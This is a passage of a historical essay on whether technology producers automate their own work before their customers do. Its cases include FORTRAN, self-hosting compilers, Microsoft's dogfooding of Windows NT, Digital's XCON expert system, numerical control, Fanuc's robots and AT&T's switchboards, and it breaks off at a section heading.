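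In 1954 it was also reasonable to doubt that a compiler could produce efficient programs, because none had. In *Complexity & Verification*, a dissertation on the history of programming, Zepcevski (2012) warns that programmers tend to describe that history as steady progress towards the best way to write software. Such an account will make anyone who doubted a method that later succeeded look stubborn. A better test of whether programmers resisted compilers is what they did once they had one that produced fast programs.

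### How quickly FORTRAN spread

Programmers took up FORTRAN quickly. *Automatic Programming* reports an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with 704s, a year after FORTRAN's release. More than half were using it for most of their problems, and almost all used it for some. About eighteen months after the release, Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, estimated from usage reports that it was producing over half the instructions at some sixty 704 sites. Counting instructions probably didn't distort the estimate much, since he found that FORTRAN produced programs about as long as hand-coded ones for the same job.

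The best cost records came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. It found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language.

General Motors, a customer, measured the effects of FORTRAN itself. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at the company's research laboratories, which had 15 to 20 full-time programmers. FORTRAN arrived in April 1957 and made up 40 per cent of the load on their 704 computer by the end of the year. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman says that it cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of between 5 and 10, not counting the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of a typical programming job, including computer time for compiling and debugging, fell by a factor of 2.5.

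Ryckman also estimated that the laboratories' computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the programming group had kept using assembly language. This was partly because engineers outside the group began writing their own programs. Programs also became larger and more complex, so he soon could no longer compare costs directly. General Motors used much of the money it saved on coding to do more computing.

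FORTRAN had faults. If a programmer left out a bracket, the compiler printed a message about a "nonzero level reduction". Programs of more than 300 or 400 statements usually cost too much to compile and test, until FORTRAN II let people split them into parts. Still, uptake this fast makes it unlikely that the profession was united against automation. Backus's complaint may nevertheless have been partly right. FORTRAN was most popular at newer sites, and much of its use at General Motors came from people outside the programming group, so some of the uptake may have bypassed established programmers.

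### Customers first, system programmers later

Backus's team could not write the first FORTRAN compiler in FORTRAN. They spent about 18 person-years on it and produced some 25,000 instructions. United Aircraft, MIT and the Livermore laboratory each lent IBM a programmer for the project, and Roy Nutt of United Aircraft wrote most of the features for input and output. General Motors suggested additions to the language. Customers also wanted common languages. According to Nofre and colleagues, the first people to speak of "programming languages" were mostly user groups and managers of computer installations, who wanted to move programs from one machine to another.

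IBM's staff used FORTRAN too. One engineer, John Cocke, used it to simulate a control mechanism for a proposed computer, which fully counted as production work. Two others wrote a program to prove geometry theorems. IBM also had a version, FORTRAN III, that let programmers mix FORTRAN with machine instructions and was mostly for internal use. IBM used its own product early, but nothing suggests that it was ahead of General Motors.

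IBM's operating system programmers were well behind other programmers in adopting high-level languages. An operating system manages a computer's memory and devices and decides which program runs next. They wrote OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, in assembly language, and IBM began delivering it in 1966, nine years after FORTRAN. Fred Brooks, who managed the project for much of its development, estimates in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years.

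Brooks later concluded that a suitable high-level language might have made programmers up to five times as productive. He compared OS/360 with Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began in the mid-1960s and wrote mostly in a high-level language, PL/I. IBM's programmers had produced 600 to 800 instructions per person-year on the core of OS/360. The Multics team reported about 1,200 lines of PL/I per person-year, and each line did the work of three to five instructions. The comparison is rough because the two systems were different, but the gap is large.

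System programmers had a sensible reason to wait. An engineer might run a calculation only once, so a program that was quick to write was worth having even if it ran slowly. Hopper designed A-0 for such jobs and hardly tried to make its programs efficient. But an operating system runs all day on every customer's machine. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 customers each pay $40,000 a month for a computer, and a compiled operating system wastes 10 per cent of each machine's time. The waste comes to $4 million a month, enough to pay many assembly-language programmers. Memory was also expensive, and FORTRAN had no convenient way to control devices or respond to signals from them.

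Other makers changed sooner. Burroughs designed its B5000 computer of the early 1960s around the language ALGOL, and was writing the machine's operating system in an ALGOL dialect by the mid-1960s. IBM moved more of its system programming to an in-house language, PL/S, from around 1970. At Bell Labs, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie started writing Unix in assembly language in 1969, then rewrote most of it in C in 1973. They accepted that the new version was about a third larger because it was much easier to understand and change, and could do more.

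When programmers gave up assembly language probably depended more on the kind of program they wrote than on who employed them. IBM's customers also wrote system software. General Motors and North American Aviation, for example, jointly wrote an early operating system for the 704 in 1955. But if producers generally automated their own work first, IBM's system programmers should have been among the first to give up assembly language, and they did so years after IBM's customers.

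### Compilers that compile themselves

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it translates, which makes it about the purest case of self-use in programming. Nobody can run the compiler until something has compiled it, so programmers build it in stages.

1. They write a simple compiler for a small part of L in some other language, such as assembly. It can be slow and crude.
2. They write a better compiler using only that small part of L. So far it is just text that no machine can run.
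3. They feed the text to the simple compiler, which turns it into a working program.
4. They feed the same text to the working program. It produces a fresh copy of the compiler, and they no longer need the simple one. If they repeat this step, the result should match the last copy exactly, which is a useful test for errors.

Programmers can now improve the compiler in L itself. Suppose the compiler takes ten minutes to compile its own source code, and someone adds a technique that cuts the running time of every compiled program by a fifth and takes negligible time to apply. The old compiler translates the new source code, and the result still takes ten minutes to do the same job, because the old compiler built it without the technique. When that version compiles the source code again, it produces a compiler that takes eight minutes. A third round also gives eight minutes, because the compiler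 already has the technique's full benefit, and any further gain requires another improvement.

In the early 1950s, Corrado Böhm, an Italian mathematician, described a compiler written in the language it compiled. Working compilers of this kind followed around 1960, including NELIAC, from the US Navy Electronics Laboratory, and a Lisp compiler at MIT, so computer makers were not clearly ahead here either. Burroughs wrote its ALGOL compiler for the B5000 in ALGOL. IBM wrote a later compiler, FORTRAN H, largely in FORTRAN, but only in the second half of the 1960s, when General Motors had already been using FORTRAN for most of a decade.

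### The failure of CASE tools

In the 1980s and early 1990s, software companies tried to automate more of the work that came before coding. They sold computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which developers used to diagram a company's data and the steps for processing it. The tools stored the diagrams in a shared database and checked them for gaps, such as a step that used data nobody had supplied. The more advanced tools also generated code.

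Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, reported that a year after organisations introduced CASE tools, 70 per cent of the tools were not used at all, 25 per cent were each used by only a single group, and 5 per cent were widely used, though not to capacity. Use was this low even though software developers seemed ideal customers for such tools, since they understood computers and their own trade and no regulator restricted them.

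Kemerer stressed the cost of learning. Developers had to master the tool and often also the formal design method that came with it. A common model of learning gives the effort on the *n*th project as

a × *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* is the effort on the first project and *b* sets how quickly people learn. To take invented figures, suppose that a project takes 100 days by the old method, and that the first one with a CASE tool takes 130. If effort falls by a fifth each time the number of completed projects doubles, the second project takes 104 days, the third about 91 and the fourth 83. The tool is worth having in the long run, but a manager who judges it after one or two projects will drop it.

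Iivari surveyed developers in Finland for *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (1996). Developers used the tools less when use was voluntary, and more when managers supported the tools and developers saw a clear advantage in them. Heavier users also tended to report better productivity and quality. This suggests the tools were of some use, although developers who already liked them may have both used them more and rated them more highly.

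Developers were willing to automate their own work, but they wanted to see the gain quickly, which helps explain why CASE tools failed where FORTRAN had succeeded. A FORTRAN compiler removed the most tedious part of writing a program that somebody had to write anyway, and the programmer with the 47 statements had his answer soon after a one-day course. With CASE tools, developers had to record many decisions in a new form and wait several projects for the benefit. When programmers changed the generated code by hand, the diagrams went out of date unless someone redrew them.

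### What happened to the number of programmers

The number of programmers clearly kept growing after compilers took over most of the work of writing machine instructions. The United States had at most a few thousand programmers in the mid-1950s. Government counts were well over 100,000 by 1970 and more than half a million by 1990. Definitions changed over those decades, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

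Compilers were only part of the reason, since computers also became far cheaper and businesses found many more uses for them. Compilers did make it worthwhile to write programs that would have cost too much to code by hand, as happened at General Motors. Zepcevski argues that compilers let more people into programming and made more elaborate software possible, which made the work more complex. No one can say how many programmers there would have been without compilers. The counts also leave out engineers and scientists who wrote programs as part of another job, and FORTRAN had greatly increased their number.

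More recently, American statisticians have counted "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code, separately from "software developers", who also design software. The number of programmers fell from more than half a million in 2000 to well under 200,000 by the early 2020s, while the number of developers passed 1.5 million. Some of the fall is due to new job titles and to companies moving work abroad.

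## Do technology firms put their own products to work inside the firm first?

Dogfooding, or using one's own product in daily work, got its name at Microsoft in the late 1980s. Products used this way seldom take over much of the work of making them, and not every firm dogfoods. Amazon and Google began selling cloud computing years before they moved their own main services onto it, and some of Google's have never moved.

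### How dogfooding got its name

GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* retells a story that Paul Maritz, a former Microsoft executive, told on a podcast. Jim Harris, who ran Microsoft's sales to computer makers, used to ask after a presentation whether the dogs would eat the dog food, meaning whether anyone would want the product. He may have been thinking of the television advertisements in which the actor Lorne Greene said that he fed Alpo to his own dogs.

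In 1988 Maritz was in charge of LAN Manager, Microsoft's networking software, which had no customers and was losing badly to a rival product from Novell. He told his team by email that they would have to become its users themselves. Brian Valentine, an engineering manager, then set up an internal server called "dogfood", and the name spread through the company.

So Microsoft's staff used LAN Manager because hardly anyone else would, not because they expected it to save them work. GeekWire partly credits dogfooding for Microsoft's later lead over Novell, but by then Microsoft had a much stronger product in Windows NT, so it is hard to say how much dogfooding contributed.

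### Working on unfinished Windows NT

Windows NT is the best-known case. Microsoft started the project in late 1988 under Dave Cutler. At first the programmers used OS/2, an older operating system, to develop NT. In early 1991 Cutler insisted that they switch to NT itself, more than two years before Microsoft released it in July 1993.

Over 200 developers then worked on daily builds, which were complete versions of Windows NT compiled from everyone's latest code. Developers installed each build and used it to edit and compile their next changes, so a mistake one afternoon could stop a colleague's work the next morning. NT crashed often in the early months. The developers had a strong reason to fix it, because crashes stopped their own work and everyone soon knew whose code was to blame.

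Daily use also exposes faults that a short test misses. If a program fails to release a little memory each time someone opens a file, it will pass a five-minute test and then crash the machine after a day's work. Other faults appear only at large scale. In 1997, after Microsoft had moved its staff to its own mail server, Exchange, an employee wrote to a mailing list of about 13,000 colleagues to ask why he was on it. Many replied to the whole list, and the resulting some 15 million messages overwhelmed the mail system. Microsoft later added a limit on the number of recipients.

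An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose that each of 200 developers makes one mistake a year that gets into the daily build and costs everybody an hour. Over 50 working weeks that is four mistakes a week, and the team loses

4 × 200 = 800 hours

out of the 8,000 it works each week, or a tenth of its time. A team of 400 would make eight such mistakes a week, at 400 hours each, and lose a fifth. This is a good reason to check a build before everyone installs it. Microsoft typically left the roughest versions of Windows to the Windows developers and gave other employees a steadier one.

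### Apple's typewriters and Xerox's Alto

Other firms did this before Microsoft had a name for it. In February 1980 Apple's president, Michael Scott, told staff that the company would buy no more typewriters and that he wanted the existing ones gone by the start of 1981. The memo ended, "Let's prove it inside before we try and convince our customers," according to IRCNow's *Eat Your Own Dog Food*, a volunteer wiki that repeats the text second-hand. The change caused staff some inconvenience, because an Apple II of the time showed only capital letters, 40 to a line, without extra hardware.

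But typing letters is office work, and any customer with an Apple II could have given up typewriters just as early. The memo is evidence of Apple's confidence in its product but has little to do with how Apple designed or built computers.

Xerox came closer to automating production work. In 1973 its research centre in Palo Alto, California, known as PARC, built the first Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show whole pages. Xerox eventually made well over a thousand. PARC's researchers used Altos for writing, email, programming and hardware design. Charles Thacker, the Alto's main hardware designer, wrote a program for drawing circuit diagrams on it, which PARC's engineers used in designing later machines such as the Dorado. Another program let them lay out chips on the screen. As with IBM's early systems, the computer handled the drawings and records while people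 chose the circuits.

Xerox did not sell a comparable machine to ordinary businesses until the Star in 1981, eight years after the first Alto. PARC was ahead of Xerox's customers, but Xerox's slowness in bringing out a product explains the gap as much as any eagerness at PARC does.

### Testing a product is not the same as automating the work

*Microspeak* (2011), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, describes dogfooding as using a product "in production". Programmers use this phrase to mean "in real use", whether or not the product helps to produce anything.

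Before 1991 the NT team designed, coded and debugged the system on machines running OS/2. Afterwards they did the same work on machines running NT. They learned a great deal about NT's faults from the switch, but they still had to write the code themselves. A company's entire staff can use its product every day without saving any time, so the number of users is weak evidence of how much of the work the product has taken over.

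Dogfooding is better evidence that people inside a firm will use a technology early, though not necessarily because they like it. Cutler, for example, gave his programmers little choice. Developers also use their own product to find its faults, so they have reason to keep using it when it crashes or does their work badly, whereas a customer would have reason to stop.

Their experience can also be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. Methvin (2008), in *Dog Food Is Important, But Don't Forget The Dog*, accepts that dogfooding shows whether a product works for real users doing real work, but complains that the focus on the product neglects the people using it. A Windows developer who finds a fault can often work around it or ask the colleague who wrote the code, but most customers can do neither.

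### XCON and Digital's orders

Digital's program R1, later called XCON (for "expert configurer"), did take over production work, and it is the early case closest to today's AI. It worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered.

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders left out essential parts, and others combined incompatible ones. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. In *R1 And Beyond*, Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, calls this step a bottleneck. The company had already tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary programs.

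The new approach came from outside Digital. Sam Fuller, who left Carnegie Mellon University for Digital in 1978, suggested that his former colleagues try an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, recalls in *The Formative Years* that Digital would not pay for the work until he had a prototype to show. He wrote one in about three months. It had some 250 rules and could configure simple orders for one model, the VAX-11/780.

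#### How it worked

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program's three stores of information. A database held about eight facts, such as size and voltage, on each of the 420 parts that a customer could order. A working memory held the order and the arrangement so far. The third store held rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, then do that".

On each cycle, the program found all the rules that fitted the current situation and applied one. If two rules fitted and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the program chose the more specific one. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

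One job was to plug circuit modules into backplanes, which are rows of slots inside a box.

1. The program sorted the modules, first by how urgently the processor had to respond to them and then by how fast they transferred data.
2. It chose a backplane with either four slots or nine. A box held five of the small ones. A large one could take the place of two small ones, but not of the second and third, because those drew power from different regulators.
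3. If the next module did not fit, the program checked how much space was left. If there was enough, it kept the modules in order and left some slots empty, even if this meant adding another backplane to the order.
4. If space was short, it looked for a later module that could safely go first. If there wasn't one, it added another box.

With enough knowledge at each step, the program could place every part correctly the first time, without the need for some trial and error that McDermott had expected. Getting the knowledge was the hard part, because the company had never written much of it down. McDermott showed the program's output to Digital's experts, who explained what was wrong with it, and he turned their explanations into new rules. The special cases needed about twice as many rules as the basic task.

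#### How accurate it was

In October and November 1979, six experts at Digital checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten of these concerned finer details than the technical editors normally worked out. If every mistake was in a different order, the program got 38 of the 50 right, or 76 per cent, just above the 75 per cent McDermott had promised.

Digital started using XCON regularly in January 1980 and expected it soon to get at least 90 per cent of orders right. Instead, from May to December its plants sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of roughly equal size: wrong facts about parts, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in typing in the order, and complaints about output that was actually correct. Only the first three were faults in XCON or its database. On a rough calculation, then, about

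0.40 × 3/5 = 0.24

or 24 per cent of orders exposed a real fault, much as the test on 50 orders would have suggested. XCON had probably not got worse. Digital had expected too much of it.

XCON later improved. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent.

#### What people still did

The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before they went to the technicians, who continued to assemble the machines by hand. XCON did not directly affect the engineers who designed the VAX.

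XCON also had to fit the way the plants worked. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and McDermott had designed XCON to add the missing parts. A plant manager complained that this made it less useful. The plants assembled whatever parts the customer had ordered and asked the customer about the rest, so they needed a diagram without the additions. McDermott and two people at Digital changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

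Digital planned to have a group of 12 people look after XCON, including three to collect data about parts and five to maintain and extend the program. Most of them were not AI specialists, and according to Polit they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance.

#### Savings and upkeep

Estimates usually put XCON's savings for Digital at around $25 million a year by the mid-1980s. The savings came from giving away fewer parts to make up for mistakes in orders and from assembling machines faster. A later estimate, which covered XCON and related programs, was over $40 million a year. These are Digital's own figures, and they depend on guesses about what the same orders would have cost without the programs. The people who reported the results also had a stake in them. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*,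 wrote as members of the company's expert-system team, and O'Connor had been XCON's main sponsor since 1979. Even if the lower estimate is right, $25 million was about a third of 1 per cent of Digital's 1986 revenue of roughly $7.6 billion.

The program meanwhile became much larger:

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | First full version |
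| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version, with far less duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Handled every VAX-11 model made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed each year |

The last figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing about 12 every working day. Digital kept releasing new parts, and each could require new rules or affect old ones. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly hard to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed to make changes easier. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. To train enough people for this work, Digital set up a fourteen-week course followed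 by a nine-month apprenticeship.

XCON took over most of one production task, but people still had to work out what each new part required and add rules for it to the program. Automating the task therefore created a new kind of skilled work.

#### How early was Digital?

Digital was early to use expert systems, which very few companies were using in 1980. The reasons only partly match the argument that producers adopt their own technology first. AI laboratories had done much of their work on Digital's computers in the 1970s, and Polit writes that this made the company's engineers familiar with AI. But expert systems were not Digital's product when XCON began. XCON's method came from a university, and the US Defense Department had paid for the research behind its programming language. McDermott recalls that few people at Digital at first believed XCON would amount to anything.

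Digital ran XCON on its own computers. It used an older model, the PDP-10, until August 1980, when it moved XCON to a VAX-11/780, so that a VAX was helping to build other VAXes. The switch increased the computing time for an average order from five minutes to 15.

### Firms that ran on something else

Jon Hall, who worked at Digital, recalls in *Eating Your Own Dogfood* (2010) that the managers responsible for the company's version of Unix did not use Unix themselves. They used Microsoft Windows at their desks and often switched to another of Digital's operating systems to edit text. One senior manager admitted to hating Unix but said that no other job would pay as well. This is one person's memory, and it concerns managers rather than engineers, but it shows that knowing a product well may give people reasons not to use it.

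Amazon was slower than many of its customers to adopt its own cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS began renting out storage in March 2006 and virtual servers, which customers control over the internet, that August. Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, has denied the popular story that Amazon was just renting out spare machines from its online shop. The shop did not move the last of its web servers to AWS until November 2010, more than four years after outsiders could rent them. Netflix, an AWS customer that competes with Amazon in video, was moving its streaming service to AWS at about the same time.

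Amazon took even longer to move its databases. Its consumer business ran thousands of them on Oracle's software and switched off the last one in October 2019. By then, AWS had been selling its own database service for ten years. Unlike a start-up, which could use AWS from its first day, Amazon had to replace systems that its sales depended on.

Google's record is harder to classify. For a web company, keeping its services running is part of production work, because that is how it delivers the product. Google automated a good deal of this work in the early 2000s with an internal system called Borg. Engineers specify what a program needs, and Borg finds machines to run it on and restarts it elsewhere if a machine fails. Google began selling cloud services in 2008 and offered virtual servers from 2012, roughly a decade after it began building Borg.

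But Google built Borg for its own use and has never sold it. In 2014 it released Kubernetes, a free program that does a similar job and draws on the lessons of Borg. Google was therefore years ahead of its customers in automating this work, but it kept most of its own services on Borg instead of moving them to Kubernetes.

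## Did makers of machine tools, robots and telephone equipment automate their own work early?

Outside computing, the record is mixed. Machine-tool makers adopted automatic control sooner than metalworking firms in general, though skilled people still did much of the work. The first industrial robot went to a car maker, and about twenty years passed before robots did much of the work in building other robots. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment, began replacing its switchboard operators with machines 30 years after an outsider invented the method.

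### Machines that make machines

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe, a drill or a press. It is one of the few products that can make many of its own parts. A lathe can turn the spindle and screws for another lathe, so machine-tool makers, unlike a dishwasher company, can use their product to make more of it.

An early case of machines making machines involved two firms. James Watt's steam engine leaked because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring mill that could, and he supplied most of the cylinders for the engines that Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, sold over the next twenty years. One of their first engines, in 1776, blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's ironworks, so it helped make iron, the material used for engine cylinders. But Wilkinson was Watt's customer, and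 a coal mine got an engine at about the same time. Boulton and Watt did not open their own foundry until 1796.

In the early nineteenth century, few firms specialised in making machine tools. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) describes early American factories that built textile machinery and locomotives as well as tools. Specialist toolmakers emerged as more industries began to work metal. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal parts, even though their products had little in common. Because of this overlap, which Rosenberg called "technological convergence", a toolmaker could solve a problem for one industry and then sell the solution to several others.

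Brown & Sharpe, of Providence, Rhode Island, developed one machine tool to solve a customer's problem and another to solve its own. During the Civil War, a nearby gun maker needed a faster way to cut the spiral grooves in its drills, so Brown & Sharpe designed a milling machine for the job and then sold it widely. Brown & Sharpe also manufactured sewing machines and had trouble grinding their parts accurately, so it developed a grinding machine, which it used itself before selling it to others from the 1870s.

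The history of these firms makes it hard to test whether they automated their own work early. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson 2010) points out that many types of firm invented, made and sold machine tools. A textile-machinery works that built a lathe for itself and later sold copies became a lathe producer because it had already needed one, so it only looks like a producer that automated its own work first. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan 2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas about machine tools to computing, where the line between producer and user is also blurred because the main customers in some markets are themselves technologists.

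### Numerical control

By the middle of the twentieth century, toolmaking was a separate industry with clear customers, which makes it a better test. A machinist guides an ordinary lathe or milling machine by hand, while a numerically controlled machine follows coded instructions. In the early systems, a programmer worked out the cutting tool's path as a list of positions and speeds and punched it into a tape. Electronics at the machine read the tape and drove a motor for each direction of movement. Sensors measured the tool's actual position so the machine could correct an error or stop.

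The electronics also had to fill in the path between the listed positions, a step called interpolation. Suppose the tape sends the cutter in a straight line to a point 30 mm to the right and 40 mm forward, at 25 mm a second. The line is

√(30² + 40²) = 50 mm

long, so the cut takes two seconds, and the two motors must run together at 15 and 20 mm a second. A curve is a long series of such lines. Aircraft parts often curved in several directions at once, which made them slow and difficult to cut by hand.

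The US Air Force paid for most of the early development of numerical control. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, and the Air Force later bought more than a hundred machines for its aircraft contractors. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a critical history first published in 1984, describes how the Air Force and the aircraft companies shaped the technology to suit their own needs. They chose a programming language called APT, which could describe very complicated shapes but needed a large computer. The first standard version ran on the IBM 704, for which IBM had also written FORTRAN. A small firm, Alwac, had developed a programming system for smaller computers, and an aircraft industry committee found that the system had some real advantages, but Alwac got no comparable government support.

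Numerical control spread more slowly than forecasters expected. In 1958 the magazine *Dun's Review* predicted that it would be on half of all newly made machine tools by 1963, and at an exhibition in Chicago in 1960, about forty manufacturers showed nearly 100 versions. But in 1973 fewer than 1 per cent of the machine tools in use in the United States had it.

That figure makes adoption look slower than it was, because machine tools last for decades and old ones far outnumber new ones. Duke and Brand (1981), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, report a fairer measure in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*. In a trade magazine's survey of 1976–78, 7 per cent of tools no more than ten years old had numerical control, still far below what *Dun's Review* had predicted for 1963.

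#### Were the makers ahead?

Duke and Brand use the same survey to compare machine-tool makers with metalworking industries as a whole:

| Machine tools in use, 1976–78 | Machine-tool makers | All metalworking industries |
|---|---|---|
| With numerical control | nearly 4% | 2% |
| Less than 10 years old | 23% | 31% |
| 10 to 19 years old | 37% | 35% |
| 20 years old or more | 40% | 34% |

The makers were thus about twice as far along as metalworking in general, even though their equipment was older. Among recent purchases, their lead was probably wider. If all the numerically controlled tools were less than ten years old, they would account for about

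4/23 = 17 per cent

of the makers' newer tools, against 2/31, or 6 per cent, for metalworking as a whole. The first figure is an upper limit, because the makers began using numerical control in the mid-1950s and some of their machines were probably older than ten years.

These figures fit the timing claim, with two reservations. First, averaging across metalworking obscures the customers most likely to have been ahead of the toolmakers. Noble writes that numerical control was concentrated in aircraft, aircraft engines and machine tools. Aircraft companies had a head start because the Air Force had paid for their machines, and by one engineer's account they did not put large sums of their own into the technology until 1963. Second, the figures don't measure how much toolmakers depended on the machines they owned. Noble writes that they used numerical control more for promotion than for production,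 though he gives no figures and his book is openly hostile to the way managers automated factories. His claim is plausible, though, because a toolmaker has an obvious reason to keep a working model where customers can see it, and the survey would have counted that machine too.

Data on how numerical control spread in each industry over time would also help. Romeo (1975), in *Interindustry and interfirm differences in the rates of diffusion of an innovation*, studied its spread across ten industries. But a rate of diffusion measures how fast use grows once it has begun, not when it began. In a hypothetical case, one industry buys its first machine in 1955 and takes fifteen years to reach half of its firms, while another starts in 1962 and takes six. The second has the faster rate, but the first started seven years earlier. Judging whether producers moved first therefore requires the starting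 dates as well as the rates.

#### How much of the work changed?

Toolmakers found it particularly hard to automate their own factories because they built machines in small batches, often to a single customer's specification. Duke and Brand point out that they generally could not use the mass-production methods their own products had made possible. Numerical control should have helped, since changing a tape is quicker than building new guides and fixtures for each part. But it was expensive, and the industry had nearly 900 firms making metal-cutting tools alone, most of them small. Orders also rose and fell sharply, and output dropped by 11 per cent a year between 1966 and 1971, making it a bad time to spend heavily on new equipment.

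Computers made a clearer difference in the drawing office. Designers used to redraw most of a plan by hand after a correction, to keep everything in proportion. Interactive graphics let a computer do the redrawing, and industry representatives told Duke and Brand that this made designers four times as productive. That figure is self-reported, and drawing is only part of designing a machine.

Toolmakers still depended on people on the shop floor. In 1978 skilled craft workers made up nearly a third of employees in the wider metalworking machinery industry, compared with less than a fifth in manufacturing as a whole. Output per hour in the machine-tool industry grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1958 to 1980, against 2.8 per cent in all manufacturing. Growth was slower partly because firms kept skilled workers during slumps so as not to lose them. We therefore can't conclude from the low figure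 that numerical control saved little labour, but toolmakers' own use of it clearly did not transform their industry in those years.

#### Tool and die shops

Tool and die shops make the moulds, stamps and fixtures that other factories use, usually one or a few at a time. They know machine tools as well as anyone. Salesmen promoted numerical control as ideal for small batches, and around 1960 a manager at the engineering company TRW said that within five years such shops would not be able to do without it.

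Few small firms could afford to buy it, either. According to evidence given to the US Small Business Administration in 1971, 95 per cent of small businesses did not own a single numerically controlled machine. In 1973 shops with fewer than 100 employees made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry but owned only 22 per cent of its numerically controlled equipment. The other 17 per cent of shops owned the remaining 78 per cent, so the average larger shop had

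(78/17) ÷ (22/83) ≈ 17

times as much of it as the average small one. Part of that gap is simply size, since larger shops own more machines of every kind. Noble also blames the technology's military origins. The Air Force cared more about performance than cost, and a system that needed a large IBM computer was of little use to a shop with twenty machinists. In this trade, then, technical knowledge was plentiful, but few firms had the money to act on it.

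### Robots that build robots

The first industrial robot in regular factory use was a Unimate, a hydraulic arm that repeated a sequence of movements stored in its memory. General Motors installed it in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. Its maker, later called Unimation, was a small firm founded to sell robots. General Motors had thousands of repetitive, dangerous jobs, while Unimation was building only a few complicated machines. In this case the customer automated its production work first, and car makers remained the leading users of robots for decades.

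Fanuc, a Japanese company that began as Fujitsu's numerical control business, later reversed this order in its own factories. It made robots that could load and unload numerically controlled machine tools. Around 1981 it opened a factory near Mount Fuji where robots and machine tools made parts for more robots and machine tools. Machining continued overnight with almost nobody in the building. People assembled the parts by day, and the plant had a staff of about 100.

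That same year, Duke and Brand wrote that the "unmanned factory" was out of reach for machine-tool makers, although these makers might well build one for somebody else. Duke and Brand were thinking of small American firms, for which a breakdown in such a complex system would cost too much. Fanuc could spread that cost over many similar products, and it already made most of the equipment it needed.

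By the early 2000s Fanuc's robots were also doing much of the assembly. The company reported producing about 50 robots a day in factories that could run unattended for as long as 30 days. These figures apply to particular production lines and come from a company that sells robots. People still designed the robots, set up and programmed the production lines, and repaired them. They also did some of the more fiddly assembly, such as fitting cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they bend unpredictably.

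Fanuc is therefore a strong case of self-use, and it automated physical production further than most robot users did. Its lead over customers is less clear. Robots did not do much of the work of building robots until about two decades after the first Unimate, and by then car makers were using robots to weld bodies on their assembly lines. Fanuc's own lag was shorter than the industry's because its robots came later than the Unimate. But Fanuc also set out to show customers a nearly empty factory, which served as advertising, as the toolmakers' demonstration machines had.

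### AT&T's switchboards

AT&T is a more serious counterexample because it seemed well placed to automate early. From the 1880s to the 1980s, it was the dominant telephone company in the United States. It owned Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, and regional companies that used this equipment to run local exchanges. Its operators connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. This was production work, since connecting calls is how a telephone company delivers its product.

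Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, use company archives, newspapers and census records to explain why AT&T took so long to automate this one task:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invents an automatic switch |
| 1904 | AT&T studies automatic exchanges run by independent companies |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its regional companies to automate in large cities |
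| 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones go into service in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones are on dial |
| 1940 | 60 per cent are on dial |
| 1978 | AT&T automates its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island, California |

#### By hand and by dial

On a manual switchboard, a small light showed an operator that a caller was waiting. She asked for the number and, if she could not reach that line from her own board, passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone. The first operator also timed the call and wrote a ticket for the bill. At busy times she might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, while the second operator, whose part of each call was shorter, might connect 800 to 1,000. According to the 1920 census, operators made up about 65 per cent of the telephone industry's workers.

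Once Strowger's system had dials, callers could connect their own calls. In an exchange with 100 lines, a caller who wanted line 47 first dialled 4. The dial sent four electrical pulses down the wire, and each pulse raised a metal arm at the exchange by one level. Dialling 7 then sent seven pulses, which moved the arm sideways to the seventh contact on that level and completed the circuit. Larger exchanges used several switches in a row, where the earlier digits selected a group of lines and the last two selected the line within it.

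#### Why AT&T waited

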